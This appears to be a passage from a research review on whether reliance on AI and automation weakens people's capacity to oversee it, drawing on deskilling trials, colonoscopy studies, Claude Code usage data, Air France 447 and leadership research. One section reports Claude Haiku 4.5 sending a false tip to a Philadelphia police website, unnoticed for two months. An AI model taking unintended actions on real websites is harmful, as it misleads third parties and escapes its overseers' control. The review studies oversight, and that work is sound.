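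AI can also improve training. In a field experiment on lung cancer diagnosis, He, Li and colleagues (2025) varied whether 336 medical students had AI during training, during the diagnosis itself, or both. Having AI at either stage improved their diagnoses, and having it at both worked best. Medical students are closer to the professionals who oversee AI than people paid a few dollars to solve fraction problems, so this result deserves some weight. But the training benefit came from AI used as a teacher, and an agent that settles refunds by itself does not teach the people overseeing it.

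These trials probably conflict with the others less than it seems. *Designing Against Deskilling* measured a three-point loss, which would be compatible with the six-point loss in Liu's corrected experiment, given how uncertain both are. The effect also seems to depend on whether the AI replaces thinking people would otherwise do. On this evidence, it would be wrong to assume that every use of AI makes people less ready to work without it.

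Two trials show that performance with AI can be a misleading guide to performance without it. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), AI help raised players' average score in a game from 21.5 to 27.3 out of 64 but gave them no reliable advantage in later rounds without it. Among people who had the AI, those who scored higher with it tended to score lower alone (correlation −0.31). In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who requested AI help with logic puzzles did better with it than they later did without it. People who hadn't requested help did better later, because they were still improving. A shop that ranked its clerks by their output with AI might therefore choose the wrong people to handle refunds during an outage.

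### Professionals, longer periods and the return of the AI

None of these trials took AI away from experienced professionals who had relied on it for months to do work they once did well themselves. Shen and Tamkin's participants included professional programmers, but the library was new to them. In medicine, the review *Augmentation or erosion?* found direct evidence of lost skill in only one study, a non-randomized study of doctors performing colonoscopies. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) covers a longer period, the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, but it isn't an experiment, and its data come from students on a mathematics learning platform.

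It would also be difficult to run such a trial for months, because people cheat. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of the group without AI used it anyway, as did about 25% in the next pilot, despite stricter warnings. The researchers had to move to another platform and check screen recordings. If some of Barcaui's comparison group also used AI during the two weeks, ChatGPT's real effect may be larger than he measured. The shop's own tests could have this problem, since a clerk with a phone can ask a different AI while the agent is off.

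No known randomized trial measures how well people check an AI after it has been taken away and then restored. In the terms of the refund test, these trials provide A₁ and a comparison group, but not A₃. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) likewise concludes that no one has measured how people's ability to detect errors in a particular task changes over the long run. The 1996 cockpit experiment did test people after the software resumed, but only for minutes and without modern AI.

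In a crossover session of the essay-writing study *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna et al., 2025), participants switched between writing with and without AI. Switching from unaided writing to AI somewhat resembles AI resuming control. But Liu and colleagues list the study among those with small samples, and writing an essay with ChatGPT is a different task from catching its mistakes.

The trial closest to the full sequence of removing AI and then restoring it is about loneliness. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) recruited 625 people who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. Software blocked more than thirty AI assistants on their computers, for two weeks in one group and one day in the other. When surveyed again two weeks after going back to AI, the group with the two-week break felt more competent than the other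 group, by 0.18 standard deviations, and more autonomous.

If learned dependence comes partly from low confidence, this suggests that time without AI could weaken it and that the benefit might survive the AI's return. The finding calls for caution, though, because nobody tested the participants' skills. The difference was also not significant at the end of the two-week break and appeared only afterward, whereas a benefit from practice should peak at the end of the break and then fade. Dropout was uneven as well, with 76% of the long-break group answering the last survey compared with 66% of the other group.

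The school trial by Bastani and colleagues contains some evidence about checking, though they did not design it for that purpose. On practice problems that the plain version of GPT-4 always got right, students who had it scored about 36 points out of 100 higher than students without AI, according to the paper's estimates. On problems where it always made a logical error, they scored about nine points lower. So they often accepted wrong answers, even on material their teacher had reviewed that same day. After each exam taken without the AI, students got it back in the next session. The published estimates combine all four sessions, so they don't show whether struggling through an exam alone made students more suspicious of the AI's answers.

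## Observation of workplaces where AI or automation does the routine work

Colonoscopy is one of the few kinds of work in which researchers have measured how well experienced professionals perform without AI, both before and after they started using it. During the examination, a doctor guides a camera through the bowel and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Detection software analyzes the camera's video and marks anything that looks like a growth. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Two studies from 2025 tracked this rate in examinations without AI, and it fell in Poland but not in Japan.

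### The Polish and Japanese studies

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) used records from four Polish clinics that installed detection software in late 2021. After installation, the software was on or off depending on the date. In the three months or so before installation, 19 doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%). In the three months afterward, they found them in 145 of 648 examinations without AI (22.4%), a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval: 1.6 to 10.5). All the doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged nearly 28 years of experience.

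In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), Okumura, Kudo and colleagues followed a single Japanese center from January 2021 to December 2023. The center installed detection software in half of its examination rooms and distributed patients equally between the rooms. The analysis covers 4,712 patients, half examined with AI and half without, matched to make the two groups similar.

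The study tracked performance with a cumulative sum, a running total of how far results are above or below a target. Doctors who had found adenomas in at least 25% of examinations before the software was introduced got better at finding them without AI, while those who had started below 25% showed no significant change.

### Other explanations for the results

At the same time, on January 1, 2022, Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening program, which let the clinics take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 before the AI was installed to 1,382 afterward, including those done with AI. If the waiting-list patients had fewer adenomas, the detection rate would have fallen even without a decline in the doctors' skill. The drop remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex, but the reason for the examination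 was unknown for 37% of patients.

Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, considers differences between the patients a major concern and notes that the study doesn't report how long doctors spent looking. Doctors who withdraw the camera faster usually find less.

On days when the AI software was on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, down from 28.4% before it was introduced. In randomized trials, AI usually raises detection, by about 8 percentage points in a meta-analysis that Budzyń and colleagues cite. If the software also helped in Poland, something else was lowering detection on AI days as well, such as a change in patients or a general loss of attention.

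In The ASCO Post's *Routine AI Assistance May Lead to Loss of Skills in Endoscopists*, senior author Yuichi Mori suggests that earlier trials may have overstated AI's benefit because AI use had already weakened the doctors' unaided performance. The Polish data can't test this well because the difference between AI days and other days was only 2.9 points, which could easily be chance.

The clinics with the highest detection rates at the start had the largest drops. At the clinic with the highest rate, detection fell about 12 points from 39.7%. Rates fell to 22.4% for both female doctors, who started at 37.5%, and male doctors, who started at 25.2%. Groups with unusually high rates in one short period tend to be closer to average in the next, even without AI. This may explain why some groups fell so much more than others, but it's a weaker explanation for the overall drop because the average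 fell too.

The Japanese study has a different problem. Doctors can improve a lot in three years for reasons unrelated to AI, such as ordinary practice, and that improvement could have hidden a loss of skill. The study had no comparison group of doctors who never used the software. The researchers also excluded about 70% of the patients who had colonoscopies during the study.

An accompanying editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, notes that some of the researchers had helped develop the software, but still calls the study the first robust evidence that long-term use doesn't deskill doctors. It contrasts this with a decline in Poland, which it says came after doctors stopped using AI, "especially among less experienced endoscopists". In fact, all the Polish doctors were experienced, and they were still using AI on other days.

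#### A dispute over missed cancers

The Japanese results also show that doctors found more large adenomas and more cancers in the rooms without AI. In a letter about these results, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, Henry and East (2026) suggest that the software may draw doctors' attention to trivial growths and away from dangerous ones. If so, a doctor's detection rate could rise while the examination became less useful.

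Okumura's team responded in *Reply to Henry and East* that the cancers averaged about 20 millimeters across, so the software was unlikely to have made doctors miss them. They think unmeasured differences between the patients are a more likely explanation. This seems reasonable, but it also means the matching didn't make the two groups as similar as intended.

The figures in the reply are also inconsistent. It reports 31 cancers without AI, or 1.8% of patients, which implies a group of about 1,700, but the original abstract gives 2,356. If each group had 2,356 patients, chance alone would still rarely produce a difference as large as 31 cancers against 16 (p ≈ 0.03), but the difference in high-grade adenomas, 79 against 72, would no longer be significant.

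The refund shop could have a similar problem if its agent highlighted suspicious claims for the clerks. The clerks might catch more small frauds because the agent marked them, but miss a large one that it had not marked. The number of frauds caught would still go up, so the shop should also record how much money each one involved.

### A trial that removed the AI

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) describes a Norwegian trial that followed 13 doctors before, during and after their use of AI. The trial ran from November 2021 to June 2025 and covered 5,013 colonoscopies at three clinics. Seven of the doctors were inexperienced, having done 100 to 1,000 colonoscopies. The trial scored doctors by the share of examinations in which they found at least one polyp of 5 millimeters or more.

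| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Inexperienced doctors found significantly more polyps while they had the AI software. Pedersen and colleagues had expected this gain to last, but after accounting for differences between patients, these doctors did about as well once they no longer had the software as they did before they got it. Experienced doctors showed no significant change at any stage. Three of the six found polyps more often at the end than at the beginning, and the other three found them less often.

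The trial makes large, lasting losses look unlikely, but moderate ones remain possible. For experienced doctors, the confidence interval runs from a fall of about 5 points to a rise of about 2. It overlaps with the interval for the Polish drop, so the two results are less contradictory than they look. Three of the inexperienced doctors also did 25 or fewer examinations after the software was gone. By then, their group had been in the study for almost two years on average, so ordinary learning could have offset a loss.

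The trials also measured different things. The Norwegian score excludes polyps smaller than 5 millimeters, while the Polish one counts adenomas of any size. In Poland, the average number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed (0.062 before and 0.063 after). If doctors had become worse at finding the smallest growths but no others, the decline would therefore appear in the Polish study but not in the Norwegian one.

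Pedersen and colleagues suggest instead that the harm is temporary. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. If they are right, people recover after a takeover once they have worked by hand for a while. The trial doesn't show how long this takes because it combined all the examinations from the final stage, and an average over several months could hide a bad first week. The trial also ended without giving the doctors the AI back, so it didn't measure carry-over.

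A much larger American study, also from 2026, covered over 334,000 colonoscopies at veterans' hospitals. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) reports that detection rose at hospitals that received the software, whatever the doctors' skill. This is good evidence that AI helps while doctors are using it, but it doesn't show what the same doctors could do without it.

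### Why regular alternation might matter

In both Poland and Japan, doctors kept doing about half of the examinations in the study without AI. This should protect their skills, because they never went long without practice. On days without the software, they also had to find every growth themselves, which should weaken any habit of waiting for it to mark one. Alternating could even improve their unaided work if the software showed them growths they tended to overlook and they then looked for similar ones without it.

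But doctors in both countries alternated between working with and without AI and had different results, so alternation alone can't explain why the Japanese doctors did well. The Polish clinics alternated by day and the Japanese center by room, but nothing in the results shows that this difference mattered. Neither study had a group that used AI all the time, so it's impossible to know whether constant use would have made the Polish doctors decline further or the Japanese doctors do worse.

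The Polish doctors had decades of experience and still did about half of their examinations unaided, so they should hardly have lost any skill in three months. If the software did lower their performance, it more plausibly did so by affecting their attention or effort. Budzyń and colleagues likewise suspect that doctors who rely on AI become less motivated and less focused when they work without it. They cite an experiment in which people moved their eyes less while using detection software.

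To test alternation, clinics could randomly assign doctors to use AI always, on alternate days, in alternate months or never, and then have them all examine the same recorded videos without it. Budzyń and colleagues call for randomized crossover trials, in which each doctor works under more than one arrangement. Such trials could also compare alternation with planned AI-free sessions, which some workplaces might prefer.

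People's attention to the software can also change within a day. *Computer-Aided Colonoscopy Alert Fatigue and Its Effect on Adenoma Detection*, a conference abstract from Montreal, analyzed 1,700 colonoscopies by their position in the doctor's schedule. With AI, doctors found adenomas in 49.9% of their first three examinations of the day but only 39.9% of later ones. Without AI, the rates were 39.4% and 40.9%.

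Tiredness should have lowered both sets of results, so doctors may have started to ignore the software's alerts. The refund shop should therefore check its clerks' work in the afternoon as well as the morning.

### People who supervise coding agents

People who supervise AI agents have handed over much more of the work than colonoscopy doctors, who still carry out the examination while software marks the screen. Most of the available data on what these supervisors do comes from companies that sell agents. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyzed how people use Claude Code, an Anthropic agent that writes and runs software using the company's own Claude models.

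At the time of the study, Claude Code asked users to approve each action by default. Users could turn on automatic approval, and they could interrupt the agent at any point. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and this share rose to more than 40% at around 750 sessions. Users also interrupted more as they gained experience, from 5% of turns at around 10 sessions to about 9% later. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.

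Anthropic plausibly concludes that experienced users have gone from approving the agent's every step to watching it and stepping in when necessary.

But an interruption doesn't necessarily mean the user caught an error. In Anthropic's breakdown of reasons, 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections, and 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In another 7%, users had received enough help to continue by themselves. Claude classified these reasons, and privacy rules prevented Anthropic's staff from reading the conversations.

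The data also doesn't include how many of the agent's mistakes users missed, which is the most important number for oversight capacity. If an agent makes twice as many mistakes because people give it harder tasks, users could interrupt it almost twice as often and still miss more mistakes than before.

The heavy users are also an unusual group. The analysis covers people who signed up after September 19, 2025, and Anthropic published it on February 18, 2026, so anyone who reached 750 sessions had to start about five a day. People who distrusted the agent had probably stopped using it by then. The rise in automatic approval may therefore partly reflect who stayed rather than a change in anyone's habits. The period is also too short to reveal a slow loss of skill. Anthropic has since reported that users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool, so a longer study of the same people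 would be worthwhile.

#### Approvals and harder tasks

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of permission requests and suggests that reviewing them can become a habit. The approval rate alone isn't evidence of complacency, because users should approve 97% of requests if 97% are harmless. To find out whether users are reading the requests, a researcher would need to know how often they approve harmful ones. For example, if 20 of 1,000 requests were harmful, a careful user who rejected only those 20 would have a 98% approval rate, and so would a careless user who rejected 20 harmless requests and approved all the harmful ones.

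People also seem to supervise simple work more closely than difficult work. Anthropic estimated that, among agents built by its customers, a person was involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but only 67% on the most complex ones. It suggests that long tasks have too many steps to approve individually and that experienced users may do more of the complex tasks. Errors are also likely to be harder to find in the tasks with less human involvement.

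On complex tasks, Claude Code stops to ask a question more often than users interrupt it. Such questions help when an agent recognizes that it is uncertain, but not when it is confidently wrong. For example, a refund clerk who gets used to waiting for an agent's questions could miss a parcel dispute that the agent settles without asking.

Anthropic also found that its own employees' average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Fewer interventions can be a good sign, because a better agent needs fewer corrections, but they also give people less practice at correcting it.

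### What Anthropic's engineers worried about

In August 2025, Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them (*How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic*, 2025). Respondents said they used Claude in 59% of their daily work, up from 28% a year earlier. More than half said they could fully delegate at most a fifth of their work to it, and many described checking its output closely.

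Some engineers feared losing the skills they needed for this checking, a problem the company calls the "paradox of supervision". One worried more about overseeing Claude safely than about being able to do the work alone. Another explained that engineers who track down a difficult bug by hand learn how the whole system works by reading a lot of code that turns out to be irrelevant, and that they miss this when Claude goes straight to the problem. In the terms used for the refund desk, this engineer was losing current knowledge of the situation as well as practice.

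A security engineer described a proposal from Claude that was clever but dangerous, the kind a very talented junior engineer might make. Recognizing the danger took experience. A senior engineer who had learned to program without AI felt fairly safe for this reason, but thought that someone starting out would have to work deliberately to develop the same judgment. Some senior staff also said that junior colleagues asked them fewer questions, so they had fewer chances to notice what the juniors didn't understand.

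Not everyone was concerned. One engineer had lost skills but expected to regain them if necessary. This fits the evidence on fast relearning, though an overseer who needs a week to relearn a skill won't be ready on the first day. Another disputed that getting rusty matters, because programming would never go back to how it was. That may be true of writing code, but people could still need some of that knowledge to judge what an agent has written. One engineer sometimes deliberately solved a problem without Claude to stay sharp.

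These answers are good evidence of what people at an AI company were worried about, but nobody tested their skills. The survey was not anonymous, and employees may have been reluctant to criticize their employer's product, so their worries are somewhat more believable than their praise. People with strong opinions may also have been more likely to respond. Of the employees whom the researchers contacted directly, 31% responded.

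Self-reports can also be wrong in either direction. Anthropic cites a study by METR, an independent research organization, in which experienced developers overestimated how much AI had sped up their work. Engineers could similarly misjudge its effect on their skills. A better study would test them once a year, without AI, on finding known errors in code, and compare their results with how much work they had delegated to AI since the previous test. Ideally, an outside group would run it, because Anthropic would benefit from a reassuring result.

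### Outages and sudden bans

Unplanned outages have an advantage over most workplace studies because nobody chooses which workers lose the AI, and the workers don't prepare for it. The closest well-documented event is Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT in spring 2023. In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), Kreitmeir and Raschky compared the coding output of more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries. They estimated that Italian output fell by about half in the first two working days after the ban and then recovered.

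The recovery after two days does not show that the programmers needed that long to relearn how to work alone. ChatGPT had been available for only four months, a short time to lose a professional skill. Many Italians also found other ways to reach the service, so some of the recovery may have been a return to AI. In a later version of the research with more programmers, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), Kreitmeir and Raschky found that less experienced users produced more in the short term without ChatGPT, while experienced users became less productive on routine tasks. The overall effect of losing the tool is therefore uncertain.

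Output is also a poor measure of oversight capacity. Counting how many claims the refund shop's clerks settle per hour during an outage would reveal little about how many they settle correctly. Having an experienced colleague recheck a random sample of decisions from the first morning, the third day and the last day would be more informative. Comparing these with a similar sample from before the shop began using the agent would show how quickly the clerks recover. Rechecking a sample of the agent's decisions after it resumes would show whether the clerks catch more of its errors than they did before the outage.

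A comparison based on an outage can still be misleading. Agents might fail on busy days, when the clerks would have made more mistakes anyway. Staff may also switch to another AI service, as some Italians presumably did.

### Air France 447

On June 1, 2009, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. According to the 2012 final report by France's air accident investigation bureau, the BEA, the captain had left the cockpit for a rest break, leaving two co-pilots in charge. Ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed, the readings became inconsistent, and the autopilot disconnected. One of the co-pilots took the controls.

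The pilot pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed from 35,000 to nearly 38,000 feet and lost speed. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds. In a stall, the wings no longer produce enough lift, and the remedy is to lower the nose, but the pilot mostly kept pulling it up. Neither co-pilot mentioned the warning. The airspeed readings became valid again after about a minute, but by then the crew had lost track of what the aircraft was doing.

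The captain returned about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected, when the aircraft was already falling at roughly 10,000 feet per minute. The BEA concluded that the crew never understood that they were in a stall, so they never carried out the recovery maneuver. The aircraft hit the water four minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected.

This case shows that qualified people can notice at once that automation has stopped, take over immediately and still fail to understand the situation in time. The crew had authority and were certainly paying attention by then, but they did not correctly understand the aircraft's state or how to respond to it. The 747 pilots who later faced false airspeed readings in a simulator had similar difficulty, so the problem was not limited to these two people.

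The accident does not establish that years of automation had eroded the co-pilots' skills. The BEA found that they had no training in flying by hand at high altitude or in handling unreliable airspeed there, so they may never have learned the skills they needed. The stall warning also stopped at very low measured speeds and could start again when the pilot lowered the nose, so the correct action could seem to make things worse. Poor warning design, missing training, surprise and lack of practice could all have contributed, and one accident can't show how much each mattered.

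A single accident can't show how often pilots fail when they take over from automation. The BEA examined other flights on which airliners had lost their airspeed readings in similar conditions, and those crews had kept control. Anyone who read only the report on Air France 447 would overestimate the danger of such a failure. But the other flights don't prove that pilots are well prepared, since some crews may have kept control mainly because the readings returned quickly.

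### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

In July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's models, sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. The site marked the tip as spam, which limited the harm. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable" (Fortune, *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, 2026). Anthropic disclosed the incident in October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, along with other unintended actions on real websites. The company described the overall impact of these actions as minimal, but suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations.

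The incident shows that an AI system can do something on a real website that nobody intended, and that two months can pass before the people affected find out, even when the company responsible has extensive AI expertise. It doesn't show that the company's staff had lost any ability. They may have been able to recognize the tip as false immediately but not looked at it at the time. There may have been too much activity for anyone to read, or nobody may have had the job of reading it. Each explanation would need a different remedy, and retraining staff would help with none of them.

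The two months also include both the time before anyone noticed and the time the company then took to tell the police. The main failure was in reporting if Anthropic noticed within a few days, but in monitoring if it noticed just before telling the police. An organization that wants to learn from such incidents should record when the system acted, when someone noticed, when someone stopped it and when the people affected found out.

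The delay would matter more in a business that kept running. The refund agent in the example makes five wrong decisions a day, so it would make about 300 in two months. Clerks who were able to correct each one could still do little about the money already paid out.

Known incidents also make people seem quicker to notice errors than they are, because an error nobody finds has no detection time. Suppose an agent makes ten serious mistakes, and its overseers find four after an average of two weeks. Their records will show that average but not the six mistakes they missed. To estimate how many mistakes remain, the overseers would have to reexamine a random sample of old decisions, including those nobody had complained about.

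## Surveys and team studies of dependence on leaders

Since the 1970s, researchers have studied what lets a team manage without its leader, as the refund clerks must manage without their agent during an outage. Most of these studies use questionnaires, so they record what people said about their work and seldom measure what they could do once their leader was gone.

### Substitutes, neutralizers and enhancers

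In 1978, Steven Kerr and John Jermier proposed that some features of workers, tasks and organizations act as substitutes for leadership, making a leader's guidance unnecessary. They also described neutralizers, which prevent a leader from having an effect but do not replace the leader's guidance. Howell, Dorfman and Kerr later added enhancers, which make a leader's behavior more effective.

The refund desk could have had all three before the agent arrived:

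- Substitute: with a clear written returns policy, clerks can decide most missing-parcel claims without asking the manager. Thorough training could have the same effect.
- Neutralizer: the manager works in another city and has no say over pay, so advice arrives late and clerks have little reason to follow it. They still need the advice.
- Enhancer: the manager can award bonuses, so clerks take the same advice more seriously.

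To test the theory, researchers measure the leader's behavior (L), the feature (S) and an outcome (Y), such as job performance, and estimate this equation:

Y = b₀ + b₁L + b₂S + b₃LS

The leader's effect is b₁ + b₃S, so it depends on the feature S only if b₃ is not zero. Statisticians call this dependence an interaction. If guidance normally helps, b₃ must be negative for both a substitute and a neutralizer. For a substitute, b₂ must also be positive, because a substitute has to help people by itself.

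The invented scores below show how many of 20 bad refund requests the clerks catch, depending on whether the manager guides them and whether the feature is present.

| Type of feature | Neither | Guidance only | Feature only | Both | b₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substitute | 8 | 14 | 14 | 14 | −6 |
| Neutralizer | 8 | 14 | 8 | 8 | −6 |
| Enhancer | 8 | 14 | 8 | 18 | +4 |
| Helpful feature without an interaction | 8 | 14 | 12 | 18 | 0 |

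Researchers can't distinguish a substitute from a neutralizer by the interaction alone, even though clerks who lose their manager score 14 with the substitute and 8 with the neutralizer. A feature can also be useful without any interaction. In the bottom row, losing the manager lowers the clerks' score by six points with or without the feature, so the feature isn't a substitute. But clerks without a manager score 12 with the feature and 8 without it. If the job requires 11, the feature makes them ready to work alone.

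### How the theory fared

Researchers found few of the interactions that the theory predicts. In *Culture-Free Leadership Effectiveness Versus Moderators of Leadership Behavior*, Farh, Podsakoff and Cheng (1987) studied leaders in Taiwan who rewarded good work. These rewards were associated with better performance and satisfaction, and none of the situational features the study examined reversed this. Reversal is a stricter test than the theory requires, since a substitute only has to weaken a leader's effect.

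Poor questionnaires could have hidden real interactions. Kerr and Jermier had used 55 statements to measure 13 possible substitutes. In *Do substitutes for leadership really substitute for leadership?*, Podsakoff, Niehoff and colleagues (1993) wrote a 74-item replacement and tested it on 372 employed MBA students. It measured the possible substitutes more reliably, so they used it with 612 employees of three organizations. Many of the 13 possible substitutes helped predict employees' performance, attitudes and understanding of their role, but few changed the leader's effect in the way the theory requires.

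In *Transformational Leader Behaviors and Substitutes for Leadership as Determinants of Employee Satisfaction*, Podsakoff, MacKenzie and Bommer (1996) reported a larger survey of 1,539 employees across many industries and job levels. Leaders' behavior and the substitutes each predicted outcomes, but again few of the expected interactions appeared. The same researchers also combined 22 studies in a meta-analysis and found that leader behavior and substitutes together explained more of the differences between employees than leader behavior alone. This supports the direct effects of substitutes (b₂) but not the interaction.

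Better questionnaires only partly solve the measurement problem, because the interaction term multiplies two imperfect scores. If each scale has a reliability of 0.8, meaning that 80% of the variation in its scores reflects real differences, the product has a reliability of about 0.64 when the two scales are uncorrelated. Researchers are therefore more likely to miss interactions than direct effects.

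Dionne, Yammarino and colleagues (2002), in *Neutralizing substitutes for leadership theory*, suggested that the significant effects in earlier studies might have come from the bias of asking the same people about causes and outcomes. They sampled 49 organizations, where 940 subordinates rated 156 leaders. They tested whether leadership interacts with its substitutes, and also whether leaders work through substitutes, as when a manager writes a good returns policy that then helps the clerks. After controlling for the bias, they found essentially no support for either idea, though leaders' own behavior still mattered.

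The sample of 156 leaders was large enough to detect a strong interaction but could have missed a weak one. If each leader counts as one observation, a sample of this size has about an 80% chance of detecting an interaction that explains 5% of the remaining variation, and less than an even chance if it explains 2%. So written rules or training probably do not usually replace a leader completely, but they might often replace a small part of what the leader does.

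### Same-source bias

Suppose a clerk fills in a questionnaire while in a good mood and rates the manager as helpful, the returns policy as clear and their own work as excellent. A colleague who has just had a bad week gives low ratings to all three. Helpful managers and clear policies will then appear to produce excellent work, even if none of the three affects the others. Researchers call this same-source or common-source bias.

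If mood accounts for a fifth of the variation in each rating, any two ratings will have a correlation of 0.2 even if they have nothing else in common. In a survey of 1,539 people, that correlation is highly statistically significant. A larger sample wouldn't remove it, because each person would still rate both the cause and the outcome.

The direct effects of substitutes on outcomes are the results most exposed to the bias, although defenders of the theory can cite them as support regardless of the interactions. If a respondent's mood raises all their ratings by the same amount, managers, policies and performance will appear linked. Mood doesn't normally make the manager's apparent effect depend on the policy, so it explains the many direct effects better than the few interactions.

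Evidence from separate sources is more useful. In a survey of 1,235 employees and their 265 leaders, Podsakoff and MacKenzie asked employees about their attitudes and took performance ratings from supervisors. Leader behavior and substitutes explained attitudes better than performance, which is what the bias from using a single source would produce, though they thought other causes might also contribute. Keller followed research and development teams over time and found that two of seven substitutes, ability and intrinsically satisfying work, affected later performance. The effect of ability is unsurprising, but this kind of direct effect matters when a leader is away.

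*Substitutes for leadership, or not* (2005) continued the argument in an exchange of letters. Dionne and Yammarino criticized the concept and how researchers had measured and tested it, and they debated its usefulness with Howell and Villa. The refund shop can avoid much of this dispute by scoring decisions against known correct answers. It would still have to vary the conditions, because a desk with a good policy may also have a good manager, which would make their effects hard to separate.

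### Leaders who create both confidence and dependence

Staff may come to depend on a leader who is good for them in other ways. Transformational leaders set out an appealing vision, act as role models, encourage people to question assumptions and give them individual attention. In *The two faces of transformational leadership*, Kark, Shamir and Chen (2003) surveyed 888 bank employees under 76 branch managers. Employees with more transformational managers reported feeling more empowered but also more dependent on the manager.

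Dependence was statistically associated with personal identification (defining oneself partly through one's leader), and empowerment with social identification (defining oneself partly through one's group, here the bank branch). A manager who encourages loyalty to the team rather than to themselves might therefore get confident staff who depend on the manager less. But the survey can't establish this, because employees may come to identify with their manager as a result of depending on them, and nobody tested how the branches worked when the manager was out.

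*A Double-edged Sword* (Eisenbeiß and Boerner, 2013) examined whether dependence affects people's work. The study surveyed 416 research and development staff at 11 companies and one research institute, mainly in Germany. The survey's 13 statements about dependence fell into five groups, which correspond loosely to parts of oversight capacity.

| Kind of dependence | Example of what people agreed or disagreed with | Closest part of oversight capacity |
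|---|---|---|
| Guidance | They find it hard to work without the supervisor's guidance | Skill, or confidence in it |
| Uncritical acceptance | They accept the supervisor's views without challenging them | Willingness to overrule |
| Motivation | They would be less committed if the supervisor left | Attention |
| Effort | They are less enthusiastic while the supervisor is on vacation | Attention |
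| Approval | They try to win the supervisor's recognition | Willingness to overrule |

Staff whose leaders were more transformational reported more dependence (a standardized coefficient of 0.32), and more dependent staff reported less creativity (−0.28). Multiplying the two coefficients gives an indirect link of −0.09 between leadership and creativity. This offset a little under half of the direct link of 0.21, so transformational leadership still went with slightly more creativity overall (0.12).

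These links are weak. The simple correlation between dependence and creativity was −0.17, so dependence accounts for about 3% of the variation in creativity. Participants also rated everything themselves in one online survey. Eisenbeiß and Boerner checked for same-source bias by testing whether a single factor could explain the answers, and it fitted badly. But that test could easily miss the effect of a mood that accounted for a fifth of the variation.

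Mood is nevertheless a poor explanation for this result, because it should push ratings of dependence and creativity in the same direction, and the correlation was negative. Self-image is a more plausible explanation. People who like to see themselves as independent thinkers will probably deny that they accept their supervisor's views unchallenged and also say that they suggest new ways of doing things. Dependence may also be a result of low creativity rather than its cause, if people with few ideas rely more on their supervisor.

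Having leaders rate their staff's creativity avoids some of these problems, but studies using this method have had mixed results. Of four field studies that Eisenbeiß and Boerner list, two found that transformational leadership was associated with more creativity, one found no significant direct link, and one found that it was associated with less innovative behavior. Basu and Green, who found the negative link in 225 pairs of leaders and followers, suspected that transformational leaders may suppress views that differ from their own. Leaders who dislike dissent may also rate dissenters as less innovative, so this method can be biased too.

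Eisenbeiß and Boerner found that dependence rose even with the ethical form of the leadership style, which is the form their questionnaire describes. They therefore disagree with scholars who have argued that only self-serving leaders make people dependent. If Eisenbeiß and Boerner are right, choosing well-meaning leaders won't prevent dependence.

Dependence may also go unnoticed because it can make people more helpful. In two studies, Lu, Liu and Huang (*Follower Dependence, Independence, or Interdependence*, 2020) compared three ways transformational leadership might lead people to do useful things outside their job description, such as helping colleagues. Personal identification with the leader was a stronger route than feeling empowered or having a good working relationship. They conclude that transformational leadership theory may be a theory of dependence rather than independence.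 That is a large inference, because they used identification as a stand-in for dependence, and an employee can admire a manager and still work well alone. But the result does suggest that a manager who sees a helpful, committed team shouldn't assume it can work without them.

### An experiment with directive and empowering leaders

Experiments can separate the effect of a leader from the effect of who works for that leader. Lorinkova, Pearsall and Sims, in *Examining the Differential Longitudinal Performance of Directive Versus Empowering Leadership in Teams* (2013), put 300 business students into 60 teams of five for a three-hour military simulation. Two members of each team gathered intelligence about hidden targets, two sent out aircraft and other equipment, and one led. In each of ten rounds, the members had three minutes to place their equipment, and the leader then had 90 seconds to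 change the placements.

The researchers trained half the leaders in a directive style, which meant making a plan without the team and giving instructions. They trained the other half in an empowering style, which meant asking for ideas and letting the team decide. They assigned each team a style at random, then chose as leader the member most comfortable with it. The experiment therefore compares different leaders, each suited to their style, rather than the same person switching between styles.

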